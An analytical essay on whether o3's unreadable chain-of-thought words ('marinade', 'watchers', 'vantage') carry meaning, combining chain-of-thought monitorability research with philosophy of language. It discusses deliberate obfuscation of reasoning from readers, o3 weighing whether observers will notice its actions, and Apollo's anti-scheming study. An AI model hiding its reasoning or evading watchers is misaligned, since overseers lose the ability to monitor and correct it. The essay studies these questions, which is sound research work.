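# Whether unintelligible AI reasoning text can carry meaning for people

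## The text in question and the rival explanations

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working notes, usually called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers train models to do this because the notes make the answers better. Most of the time, they read like a person's notes on a hard exercise. Partway through an equation, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek was training wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of the training, includes this passage, which is easy to understand without explanation.

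OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, sometimes wrote reasoning text that is hard to understand. One sentence starts with a plain guess that some unnamed "they" will rely only on tests, then continues, "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Some of these words then recur more than ten times. All of them are English, but it is hard to say what the sentence claims. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) quotes the passage in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* and finds it hard to see how it could amount to thought. That impression might be right, or the words might have a use that people have not worked out. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how such text is produced.

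### How a model writes its reasoning and reads it back

A chain of thought grows one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word.

1. The question enters the network as a row of tokens.
2. The network computes over the whole row once, layer upon layer. This is a forward pass, and its result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the row.
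4. The network runs again on the longer row, so that the token it has just written is now part of its input.
5. The loop goes on until the model writes a marker that closes the reasoning. The answer then follows by the same loop.

Only the markers around the reasoning set it apart. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) complains in *Armin Ronacher's Thoughts and Writings* that the industry has made reasoning traces sound exotic when they "really are just text".

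The loop helps because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. Information moves upward through the layers. Later positions can use the activations at earlier positions (the numbers the network computed there), but a result in the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. For example, a model that can manage one multiplication per pass can work out 17 × 23 × 31 by writing 391, reading it back, and multiplying it by 31 to get 12,121.

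A written token can therefore help in two ways. It can be a note, as 391 is, and then it matters a great deal that the model did not write 392. It can also allow more computation, because every extra token brings another forward pass, whose activations later passes can use. A filler token such as a dot might do this as well as a number.

Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use the chain of thought as people use language, because those models learned from human text. They grant that nothing in the architecture ensures this, and that a model's tokens could in principle have "completely different meanings that we are unable to decode".

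Neuralese is reasoning that a model passes from one step to the next as vectors, which are long rows of numbers, instead of words. The term spread in September 2026 after reports that OpenAI's Astra model does something partly like this. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, and Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, covered the reports. Unlike neuralese, o3's marinades are text in a familiar vocabulary, but people still cannot read them.

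### Why the training leaves the wording alone

Before any reasoning training, a language model has learned to continue human writing, so its first chains of thought look human. How they change during training depends on what is rewarded. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final result. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding correct answers and the use of the right tags around the reasoning, and it deliberately did not constrain the text between the tags.

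The arithmetic shows how little the wording counts. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. Each attempt *i* earns a reward *r*, and the training program turns it into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, while twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. That advantage applies to the whole attempt, so in a right attempt the update raises the probability of the step that solved the problem, the false start before it, and any stray "marinade" after it. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought in such training to the network's activations, because the training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded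 answer.

One term in DeepSeek's formula constrains the wording somewhat, by penalising the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of a reference copy. But the company gave this term a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model. Meta's code-generation team dropped the term altogether when it trained Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025).

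Probably few finished products have reasoning shaped only by outcome-based training. R1-Zero mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained its successor with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please a reader may indirectly make the reasoning easier to read too. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during some of its training. A legible chain of thought is therefore weak evidence about what outcome-based training does on its own.

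### Legible, faithful and functional

People who say that a chain of thought "makes sense" may mean any of three things. Text is legible if a human reader can follow it. It is faithful if it accurately reports what led the model to its answer. It is functional if its presence changes how well the model does. A good student's exam working has all three properties, but a text can have one without the others.

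A model's reasoning text can be legible without explaining or affecting its answer. For example, a chemistry quiz prompt might accidentally include the answer key, "C". The model could write four clear sentences about electron shells and choose C, even though it copied the key and would have given the same answer without writing any reasoning.

A second model gets the same quiz and writes "parted ledger C". Over months of training, "ledger" has become this model's regular word for a leaked key, and the phrase correctly reports where the answer came from. No outsider can follow it. Copying a letter takes no working, so deleting the phrase changes nothing. This text is faithful without being legible or functional. (The example assumes that a word can have a meaning which no person shares, and philosophers have had a good deal to say about that.)

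A third model might write sixty dots before giving the right total when adding a long list of numbers, and get the total wrong more often without the dots. The dots are functional, but they contain no description of the calculation and no steps a reader could follow.

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers two terms that are useful when people confuse these properties. Reasoning *tokens* are what the model produces and uses to reach its answer. Reasoning *text* is what an English speaker gets by reading those tokens as English. When training optimises only the answer, the tokens only have to serve that answer, and the English reading may or may not describe how they do so. Such training also doesn't guarantee that the tokens affect the answer, a point made in the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

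An unreadable passage lacks legibility by definition, but whether it is faithful and whether it is functional are questions that each need separate evidence. If o3 did worse without its marinades, that would show that they had a function, but not that they meant anything.

### Six causes and what each predicts

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text and allows that several may operate at once. We would expect different results from two simple tests depending on the cause. One test is to remove the odd words and see whether the model does worse (an ablation), and the other is to count how often each word occurs.

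The explanation that has attracted the most speculation is that the model develops a **new and better language**. This might begin with a single word. In o3's reasoning, for example, "watchers" came to refer to people who might be reading the chain of thought, an odd use but one that is easy enough to guess. As more words shift and their connections grow stranger, the model would end up with a language that is more efficient for its work than English. The odd words would then express real steps of the reasoning, and removing them should hurt performance a great deal. 1a3orn also expects their frequencies to follow something like the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, which holds for human languages. Under this law, the frequency of the word at rank *r* is roughly proportional to 1/(*r* + *b*)ᵃ, where *a* and *b* are constants, so a few words are very common and many are rare. This test is weaker than the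 first because hitting typewriter keys at random, space bar included, produces a rather similar curve. Failing it would therefore be stronger evidence against a language than passing it would be for one.

**Spandrels** are habits that training reinforced because they happened to accompany success, and they need not serve any purpose. 1a3orn compares them to the red socks an athlete keeps wearing after a lucky win. The advantage formula makes this possible because it gives a mistake in a successful attempt the same credit as the insight. Meta's team saw a pattern consistent with this explanation. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later, once some gibberish attempts had succeeded and been reinforced. If the odd words are spandrels, removing them should hurt performance little or not at all, and there is no reason to expect their frequencies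 to follow the law of a language.

In practice "a little" is hard to interpret. Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, which sets out the mechanism in detail, describes a model that approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded for obeying a hidden rule, such as favouring Canadians. After training, its answers obeyed the rule 99.5% of the time. Andy Arditi, one of the researchers who had built the experiment, then forced the model to answer immediately with no reasoning. The figure fell to 73.6% under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that did not ask for reasoning. Biddulph calls the reasoning vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation. That could well be right, but random guessing would score 50% on this task, so the model lost 52% of its advantage over guessing under the original instructions and 37% under the others. Removing the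 text can't easily show whether the words helped the model or it had merely never answered without them. The researcher Jozdien, commenting under 1a3orn's post, takes the intermediate view that the odd tokens are not part of the reasoning but may have become slightly useful anyway, perhaps because each one triggers another forward pass in which reasoning takes place.

**Context refresh** starts from the fact that everything a model has written stays in its input and influences what comes next, so a model stuck in a rut tends to stay there. A stretch of nonsense might push the old pattern far enough back for a new one to start. In one transcript, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" over and over, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then reasons its way to a clear decision. If this explanation is right, the odd words should come in large blocks, and removing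 them should hurt performance somewhat, or at least make it less likely that one of several attempts succeeds. Their frequencies need not resemble those of a language. 1a3orn adds that models with access to tools should produce less of this text because they have other ways to interrupt a pattern. The comparison with a person taking a walk is anthropomorphic, and 1a3orn expects critics to object to it, but it relies only on the undisputed claim that recent text strongly influences the next token.

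**Deliberate obfuscation** means that a model words its notes so that people cannot read them. If this explanation is right, odd words should be more frequent in tasks where a human reader seems likely. 1a3orn doubts that ordinary outcome-based training would produce such obfuscation.

**Natural drift** is the explanation that the model's language has changed without becoming any better for reasoning. People isolated on an island for four centuries would also come to speak differently, though not necessarily in a way that suited the island. If drift is the explanation, holding a model to normal language should not hurt its performance. DeepSeek's language reward did lower performance slightly, and 1a3orn infers from drops like this that drift is probably not the complete explanation. That inference seems weak for o3, because DeepSeek's reward counted words in the intended language. This is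 relevant to Chinese appearing in English notes, but hardly to an English word used in a new way. The two tests also don't help much in telling drift from an improved language. In either case, the changed words would carry steps of the reasoning, so removing them should hurt performance, and their frequencies should resemble those of a language. Translating the chain into standard English would be a better test, because it should lower performance if the model had found a better way to think, but not if the words had merely drifted.

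The last proposed cause is a clash of **conflicting learned tendencies**, which 1a3orn calls shards. A distracted person might mix up two sound habits and put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. A model's muddle can only appear in its tokens. If this is the cause, odd wording should turn up on untypical questions, such as those that combine two difficult subjects rarely found together, and it should not increase hugely during training. 1a3orn does not say what removing the odd words would do. If they are only noise from the clash, removing them should be harmless and might even help, and their counts should vary with the type of question.

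### Three readings of the same words

Gibberish can also come from a fault in running the model rather than from its training. A host may load a damaged copy, leave out a marker that the model expects, or set the sampling temperature too high. Temperature controls how often the program draws improbable tokens, and DeepSeek lowered it to 0.7 for one stage of training because higher values produced incoherent text. Gibberish caused by such a fault should disappear once someone runs the same model properly.

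1a3orn arranges the six causes on a chart with two axes, whether the odd language is useful and whether it is thought, and believes that speculation has crowded too much into the corner where it is both. For the question of whether people could ever understand the text, the causes fall into slightly different groups:

- **Meaning that people have not learned to read.** A new language, natural drift and obfuscation all belong here. The text has content, and someone with the right key could put it into English. The content need not be useful to the model: as Biddulph notes, a chain of thought can give the true reason for an answer and still have played no part in reaching it.
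- **Function without meaning.** Context refresh belongs here, as do tokens that merely provide room for computation. The model does worse without them, but there is nothing to translate.
- **Neither meaning nor function.** This covers spandrels in the strict sense, clashes between learned tendencies, and faults in running the model. A reader who finds a message in such text has put it there.

The second reading has some support, but it can explain only so much. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that extra tokens can improve an answer even when they carry no meaning. In its own experiment on school arithmetic, though, models trained on swapped traces fell far behind models trained on correct ones as the problems required more operations. Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared pairs of traces that contained the same facts, operations and intermediate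 values but differed in wordiness. The wordier trace helped, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points, but the gain depended on the quality of the additional prose and not just its length. Extra tokens can therefore help, but on harder problems they seem a poor substitute for the right content. Both results concern fairly ordinary traces, so they suggest what to expect from o3's stranger passages but don't settle how to explain them.

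One explanation need not fit a whole model, or even a whole transcript. 1a3orn imagines a token that starts as a spandrel, survives because it happens to clear the context, and later comes to serve a function in the reasoning. The fragments also suggest a mixture. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of o3 from before its safety training. They separate words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", whose use shifted in a direction they could trace, from words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", which they associate with degenerate reasoning. Some words fit both groups. In one of their transcripts, the model considers whether anyone will notice that it is running code and writes, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". It then explains that they will know because the code goes through a visible function,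 so "vantage" here seems to mean something like a view of the conversation. In "vantage illusions parted illusions", nothing nearby gives a reader a way to check a guess at the word's meaning.

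## What it takes for text to have meaning

In the chemistry quiz, one model had come to use "ledger" regularly for a leaked answer key, although no person used the word that way. Whether the word could mean that depends on what gives words their meaning. Philosophers have given several answers, nearly all of them with human speakers in mind. These answers don't easily fit a chain of thought, because the same network writes and reads it, and nobody else has to understand it for the network to reach the right answer.

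### Symptoms and messages

The verb "mean" covers two relations. Spots on a child's skin mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, points out that nobody can sensibly say "those spots mean measles, but he hasn't got measles". But the three rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang by mistake. Grice calls the first relation natural meaning and the second nonnatural meaning.

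An odd word in a chain of thought could easily have natural meaning. Suppose a model repeats "disclaim" mostly when it is stuck. The repetition is then a symptom of being stuck, and someone monitoring the model could use it as a doctor uses spots to diagnose an illness. It wouldn't follow that the model was expressing anything by the word.

Nonnatural meaning, unlike natural meaning, depends on a speaker's intentions. On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. He compares two ways of informing Mr X that his wife is too friendly with Mr Y. A photograph of the pair has no nonnatural meaning, because it will make Mr X suspicious even if someone leaves it in his room by accident. A drawing does have nonnatural meaning, because it will make him suspicious only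 if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle.

In a chain of thought, the speaker and the audience would be earlier and later forward passes of the same network. This need not rule out meaning, since people write shopping lists for themselves, and Grice later tried to extend his account to diary entries and other utterances without an audience. His requirement that the audience recognise the speaker's intention is harder to meet. When a model writes 391 and then multiplies it by 31, the note works because later passes treat it as the product, which doesn't require one pass to recognise what another was trying to do. On a strict reading of Grice, then, the entire chain of thought probably lacks speaker's meaning, including the parts in ordinary English. This makes his account a poor test for odd words, because it puts "391" and "marinade" in the same class.

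The possibility of error is the part of Grice's distinction that applies well to reasoning text. If a model writes "ledger" when no answer key has leaked, and then goes on as though one had, the word is wrong in a way that the bell can be but the spots can't.

### A language with one user

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known argument against words that only one speaker understands. Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation that nobody else could know about. He argues that the man cannot distinguish between using "S" correctly and merely thinking he has, so "S" has no correct use.

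This argument is about a language that nobody else *could* learn, because its words refer to things that only the speaker can know, though people often remember it as a proof that nobody can have a language of their own. A model's odd words are not private in this sense, because its developers can record every activation and rerun any step. Training also provides a check that doesn't depend on how things seem to the model. If the model writes "ledger" on a quiz with no leaked key, it will copy some irrelevant letter and usually lose the reward.

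Some philosophers take the argument further. Saul Kripke's influential reading, published in 1982, makes correct use depend on a community whose members can correct one another. A word that only one model uses would then have no meaning, and running a thousand copies of the model wouldn't help. The copies share their weights, so their agreement is not an independent check. (Wittgenstein's own comparison, for someone who checks a memory against the same memory, was buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm a story in it.)

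In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis holds that two parties are enough to give a signal meaning. He describes a sender who can observe the situation and a receiver who has to act, both of whom want the act to suit the situation. In the standard example, Paul Revere's lanterns, one lantern means the British are coming by land and two mean they are coming by sea. The signals have these meanings because sender and receiver both follow the rule and expect each other to follow it. The opposite rule would have worked equally well.

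Much of Lewis's account fits a chain of thought. An earlier pass may have worked out something that can reach the bottom layers of a later pass only through a token. A reward for the final answer gives both passes the same "interest", and "ledger" is as good a label for a leaked key as any other. The account fits poorly on expectations, because Lewis's sender and receiver know their convention and each knows that the other knows it. It would be a stretch to attribute that knowledge to two runs of the same layers.

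Convention may not be necessary for meaning. When somebody says "We're all cremated equal", listeners immediately understand "created", although no convention gives "cremated" that meaning. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Davidson uses such slips to examine three assumptions about the literal meaning of words: that it is systematic, that speaker and hearer share it, and that they learned it beforehand as conventions. The slips count against the third assumption, because communication requires the two people to share an understanding of the speaker's words at that moment, and they can reach it on the spot. Davidson concludes that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have supposed. Michael Dummett objected that this would undercut Davidson's own work on meaning. Lepore and Ludwig, who reviewed the exchange, remark that the two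 often seemed at cross-purposes.

If Davidson is right, "vantage" can mean a view of the conversation even if no dictionary lists that meaning. But his listeners succeed because they have clues. When someone says "cremated" for "created", the standard reading is absurd and the two words sound alike. "They can inspect vantage of conversation" offers clues of that sort, while "vantage illusions parted illusions" offers hardly any. Davidson's speakers also intend to be understood. In another essay in the same collection, he imagines two people without a common language, and says that the best the speaker can do is apply a limited stock of sounds consistently to things they can both observe. Outcome-based training might well favour consistency, because a note that means something different every time is no use to later passes, but it gives a model no reason to choose things that a person could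 observe too.

### Content from use and from history

Other accounts don't require intentions or expectations. Brian Skyrms's *Signals* (2010) keeps Lewis's game but drops the assumption that the players are rational. A sender and a receiver that simply repeat whatever was rewarded can still develop a working code. In the simplest game, with two equally likely situations, two signals and two acts, even very crude trial-and-error learning produces such a code. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it shifts the probabilities of the situations (or of the acts).

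This is the easiest standard for odd reasoning text to meet, and it is arguably too easy, since measles spots also shift probabilities. Grice made a similar objection to an earlier theory that explained meaning by a sign's tendency to cause beliefs. Seeing a man put on a tail coat leads people to conclude that he is going to a dance, but the coat doesn't *mean* that in the way a sentence would.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 account adds that what a signal represents depends on its history. A honeybee's dance represents the nectar's location because past dances that matched the location led the watching bees to food, and this success explains why bees still dance that way. A dance that points to an empty field is therefore a mistake, however often it happens. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) counts learning from feedback, as well as natural selection, among the histories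 that can give a signal its meaning. Roughly, Shea proposes that in the simplest cases an internal state represents a condition if the correlation between them helps explain how the system came to succeed at what feedback trained it to do.

Reinforcement learning is a history of this kind, so a word that only a model reads can have content on Millikan's and Shea's accounts. But reward alone isn't enough, because the advantage formula also credits tokens that did nothing. For a word to have content, training must have kept it *because* it matched something, as the dance matched the nectar. A word that drifted into a new use meets this condition if the new use contributed to right answers, but a spandrel doesn't, even if it correlates closely with some feature of the problem.

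Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply a related approach to AI systems. They are externalists, who think the content of a word or a state depends partly on things outside its user. Their running example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applicants. They ask why the score is about creditworthiness rather than some complicated statistical pattern that only the network detects. They argue that the weights alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on the system's history and the community in which it operates. So a system's strange inner workings are not a good reason to think that its contents are wildly alien. When several interpretations fit, they suggest choosing the one that would give the interpreter the most knowledge.

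That seems sensible for SmartCredit, but it transfers less easily to the middle of a chain of thought, where nobody uses the word "marinade" as a loan officer uses a credit score. The word does have a history in English, and externalists hold that a word can keep its reference through a lot of confusion. But a word can also lose its reference. Gareth Evans's 1973 example was "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island after Marco Polo misunderstood it. Whether "illusions" in o3's reasoning still refers to illusions would depend on whether illusions have anything to do with how the model now uses the word. We can only use the rule about the interpreter's knowledge to choose between readings if the text contains something to know.

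### Two odd words and half a bit

An invented example shows how these ideas differ. Suppose a model that solves algebra problems scatters two odd words, "brindle" and "sallow", through its notes and uses them equally often. After "brindle", the model has a 90% chance of checking the line it has just written and a 10% chance of going on to a new line. After "sallow", these chances are reversed.

Overall, checks and new lines are equally common. Before seeing the word, then, an observer who wants to predict the next step faces a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. For an observer who sees the word and knows these percentages, the remaining uncertainty is

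−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

Each use of either word therefore carries about 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits of information about the next step.

Now take a reader who knows that the two words have opposite uses but not which is which. To this reader, "brindle" is as likely to go with checking as with moving on, so the chance of a check after "brindle" is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

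A reader who sees only the word "brindle" or "sallow" learns nothing from it. A hundred pages of these two words, with everything else deleted, would not help.

If the reader can also see the next steps, and can tell a check from a new line of reasoning, they can work out the key quickly. Each use that fits one key better than the other multiplies the odds in its favour by nine. After ten uses, nine that fit one key better and one that fits the other, the odds are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. So a couple of odd words are a small obstacle when the text around them is readable. If the next steps are also in odd words, the reader has nothing to match the words against.

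Neither calculation shows whether the words have any content for the model, because two different mechanisms would produce the same 0.53 bits. In one, "brindle" causes later passes to check the line. In the other, an activation that represents doubt about the line causes the model both to write "brindle" and to run the check, and later passes don't use the word. To distinguish them, someone could replace every "brindle" with "sallow" as the model writes and let it continue. The rate of checking should fall from 90% to about 10% if later passes use the word, and stay near 90% if they don't. In the second case, "brindle" is like the measles spots, informative to an observer with the key but of no use to the model.

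Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts theories of mental content by a similar distinction. Information principles define what a state represents by what it correlates with upstream under the relevant conditions, while use principles define it by the state's downstream effects. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither kind is sufficient alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. He describes an experiment that combined the two, in which researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found activations that tracked whether a black tile was on a given square. When they altered those activations to correspond to a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Together, these results are much stronger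 evidence that the activations represented the tile's color than the correlation alone would have been.

Swapping also avoids the problem ablation had in the loan experiment, because a swapped text is hardly less familiar to the model than the original. It also distinguishes the effect of content from that of context refresh. If any nonsense can break up a pattern, deleting the nonsense should hurt performance, but exchanging one nonsense word for another should not.

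Even if "brindle" passes the swap test, someone could translate it as either "that line looks doubtful" or "check that line". The same ambiguity arises in games as simple as Lewis's lanterns, where nothing distinguishes a report from an instruction.

### Interpreting from scratch

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would also fit the occasion. Further questions help only if the linguist has already decided how to translate words such as "same", and those decisions can be adjusted to fit any of these translations. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no fact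 about which manual was right.

More evidence might narrow down the possible translations of "brindle". If the model also reported lower confidence after using the word when it had no chance to check, "that line looks doubtful" would be a more plausible translation. On Quine's view, more than one translation will always fit the evidence, even between human languages. A person who wants to understand a model's reasoning needs a translation that works, and it would be unreasonable to reject one because another might work as well.

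Quine's project of radical translation led to what Donald Davidson, in a 1973 article, called radical interpretation. The interpreter starts with no knowledge of what speakers mean or believe, and has to work out both at the same time because each depends on the other. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" a little differently than the listener does. The listener decides by asking which interpretation leaves the friend with reasonable beliefs.

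An interpreter of a completely unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are mostly right, and assign meanings to their sentences on that basis. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. In Davidson's view it is unavoidable, because an interpreter can't identify any mistakes before he has matched some of the speakers' sentences with his own.

An interpreter can apply the principle of charity directly to a model's mathematics, but this can go wrong. An interpreter who knows the correct solution can assign to each unreadable phrase whatever step the solution needs at that point. The resulting reasoning will be flawless even if the phrases are noise. If meaning is systematic, as Davidson assumes, the translations should carry over from one problem to another. To guard against the error, the interpreter should therefore fix the translations on one set of problems and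 then use them, unchanged, to predict what the model does on others.

Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence. In a reply published in 1974, David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, from which to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis conceded that this was not a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a person. Chalmers observes that something close to it is possible with AI systems, because researchers can know almost everything about the computation. He proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal, in which a second system would take in the computational facts about a model and list the model's goals and judgements as they occur. An entry for a chess program might list the goal of winning, the judgement that a particular queen move will probably win, with a probability attached, and the further goal of making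 that move.

Ordinary chains of thought have an advantage over unreadable reasoning text as logs of this kind, because they are written in sentences. Chalmers calls them "pre-interpreted", but he argues against relying even on these, because they are often unfaithful and probably leave out a great deal.

He also insists that knowing which concepts are active is different from knowing what a system is doing with them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the content might be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either might be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. A glossary of o3's odd vocabulary would have the same limitation. A reader could be certain that "watchers" refers to possible readers of the text and that "illusions" has something to do with deceiving them, and still not know whether a sentence containing both words was a plan, a worry or a reason to be honest.

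None of this requires deciding whether models have minds. Chalmers proposes speaking of generalised attitudes, which a thermostat can have too. It represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Someone who thinks that real beliefs need consciousness can still accept that a thermostat has generalised attitudes.

### Could text be meaningful and forever unreadable?

Nothing so far rules out text that has content people can't read yet. Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, first given as a lecture in December 1973, is usually taken as an argument against a stronger possibility, a language that could never be translated into ours. If the argument works, it may be impossible for text to be meaningful but forever unreadable.

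Davidson starts from the claim that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. He believes this but admits that it does little more than define languages as things we can translate, so he looks for an argument. Speaking involves many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how anyone could attribute those to a speaker without translating the speaker's words. Someone who believes in untranslatable languages therefore needs another way to identify something as a language.

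Davidson finds two accounts in his opponents' writings of what could make something a language even if we can't translate it. One is that a language organises the world, or experience. Davidson objects that only collections can be organised. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. To say that another language sorts things differently from ours, we have to be able to pick out the things it sorts, and by then we are translating most of it. The other account is that a language, or a theory expressed in it, fits the evidence. Davidson takes fitting all possible evidence to be the same as being true, so an alien language would be one whose sentences are largely true but not translatable.

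He then argues that this description is empty. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a theory of truth for a language must imply, for every sentence in that language, a statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". If the quoted sentence is in a foreign language, the second half must translate it. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

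Even if all of this is right, it hardly affects the o3 transcripts, where the odd words appear among ordinary English ones. Davidson accepts local failures of translation, which make sense against a background of successful translation. His argument concerns a system in which no significant range of sentences can be translated, so it would only apply to a chain of thought that was odd from beginning to end.

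Sankey (1990) argues in *In defence of untranslatability* that understanding doesn't require translation. Children learn a first language when they have nothing to translate it into, and a bilingual person can understand an expression that has no equivalent in their other language. This seems right, but it does little to show that forever unreadable text could have meaning, because someone who had learned a model's language by immersion could read it, even if they couldn't translate it into English.

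Sankey also argues that people can recognise a language before they can interpret it. They can recognise a code without breaking it, and they can identify fragments of a dead language as language before anyone has translated them. But in such cases people usually know that other people made the marks, and for what kind of purpose. They lack that background for model text, and word frequencies are a weak substitute. Swapping one odd word for another would give better evidence, because it could show that the choice between them affects what the model does next, even before anyone can translate either word.

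Sankey's most damaging objection is that Davidson confuses being a language with being recognisable as one. Davidson looks for a criterion of being a language, finds that we couldn't apply any without translating, and infers that the idea of an untranslatable language makes no sense. That inference assumes that a concept has no content unless there is a test for applying it, which few philosophers would now defend. A system could organise the world in its own way even if nobody could find out.

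Davidson considers whether small steps could lead to an untranslatable language. Saturnian might be translatable into English, and Plutonian into Saturnian, while Plutonian was too different from English to translate directly. He answers that our only evidence that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian would be our own interpretation of the Saturnian's words, and we would begin to doubt that interpretation. Semantic drift in training closely resembles this case, but Davidson's answer is weaker there because developers can save copies of a model at many stages of training and compare neighbouring copies directly, so they don't have to take anyone's word for the intermediate translations. Small losses could still add up over a few hundred stages. Hernández Iglesias, who has no wish to defend relativism, makes a related criticism in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, arguing that the principle that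 all languages are translatable into one another conflicts with explanations of how languages are learned and how they evolve.

The idea that a text could be meaningful but forever unreadable therefore seems coherent, but it would be very hard to show that this is true of any particular text. If we had evidence detailed enough to show what an odd word contributes to the reasoning, we could begin to translate it. Chalmers allows for contents that neither our language nor the system's own can express, but he suggests that new notation might capture even those, though imperfectly.

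A more ordinary barrier, which could matter more, is that a translation may be too complex for people to read. Suppose the best translation of "marinade" is a list of a thousand conditions, each with a weight. The word is translatable in Davidson's sense, but no person could read a paragraph translated this way.

### What to look for

Each account of meaning points to different evidence. Roughly in order of difficulty, a researcher could look for the following:

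- For natural meaning, and for information in Skyrms's sense, a correlation between the odd word and some feature of the problem, the model's state or its next step. Counting is enough.
- For the kind of error that separates Grice's bell from his spots, occasions when the model writes the word in the wrong circumstances and then acts as though they were the right ones. This also supplies the difference between correct and incorrect use that Wittgenstein's diarist lacked. (The full Gricean intention has no agreed test in a language model.)
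- For use, a change in what the model does next when someone exchanges one odd word for another. Chalmers's combination of principles would require this change to agree with the correlation.
- For convention in Lewis's sense, signs that the choice of word was arbitrary. If developers repeat the training from a different random start, another word might end up doing the same job, with the model's later passes adjusted to match.
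- For interpretation as Quine and Davidson conceive it, a set of translations that someone has worked out on some transcripts and that goes on making sense of new ones. To meet Chalmers's standard, it would have to cover whole statements, and distinguish goals from beliefs and suppositions.
- For content as Millikan and Shea understand it, evidence that the word became common because attempts in which it matched some condition succeeded more often than attempts in which it didn't. Externalists such as Cappelen and Dever would also want to trace where the word's present use came from. Both kinds of evidence require records from the training itself, which developers rarely release.

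## The unusual vocabulary of OpenAI's models

Developers rarely release records of a model's training, but OpenAI has shared some of o3's with Apollo Research. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2025, Bronson Schoen of Apollo and colleagues published a joint study with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming. An appendix gives counts of the unusual words in o3's reasoning. These counts are more informative than the famous quotations because they cover entire tests and several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training.

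### How common the odd words are

Schoen's team compared each word's frequency in the reasoning with its frequency in web text from 2017 to find extreme outliers. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the reasoning as in the web text, according to figures quoted in a discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about machine shorthand.

Only a rare word can have a ratio that large. If a word occurs once in every 10 million words of web text, then at 60,000 times that rate it would occur six times in every 1,000 words of reasoning, roughly as often as "not" occurs in English prose. "The" makes up about one word in twenty, so its ratio couldn't be much above 20 even in a text that contained nothing else. The comparison is therefore good for finding rare words that the model overuses, but it could easily miss a fairly ordinary word whose meaning has changed.

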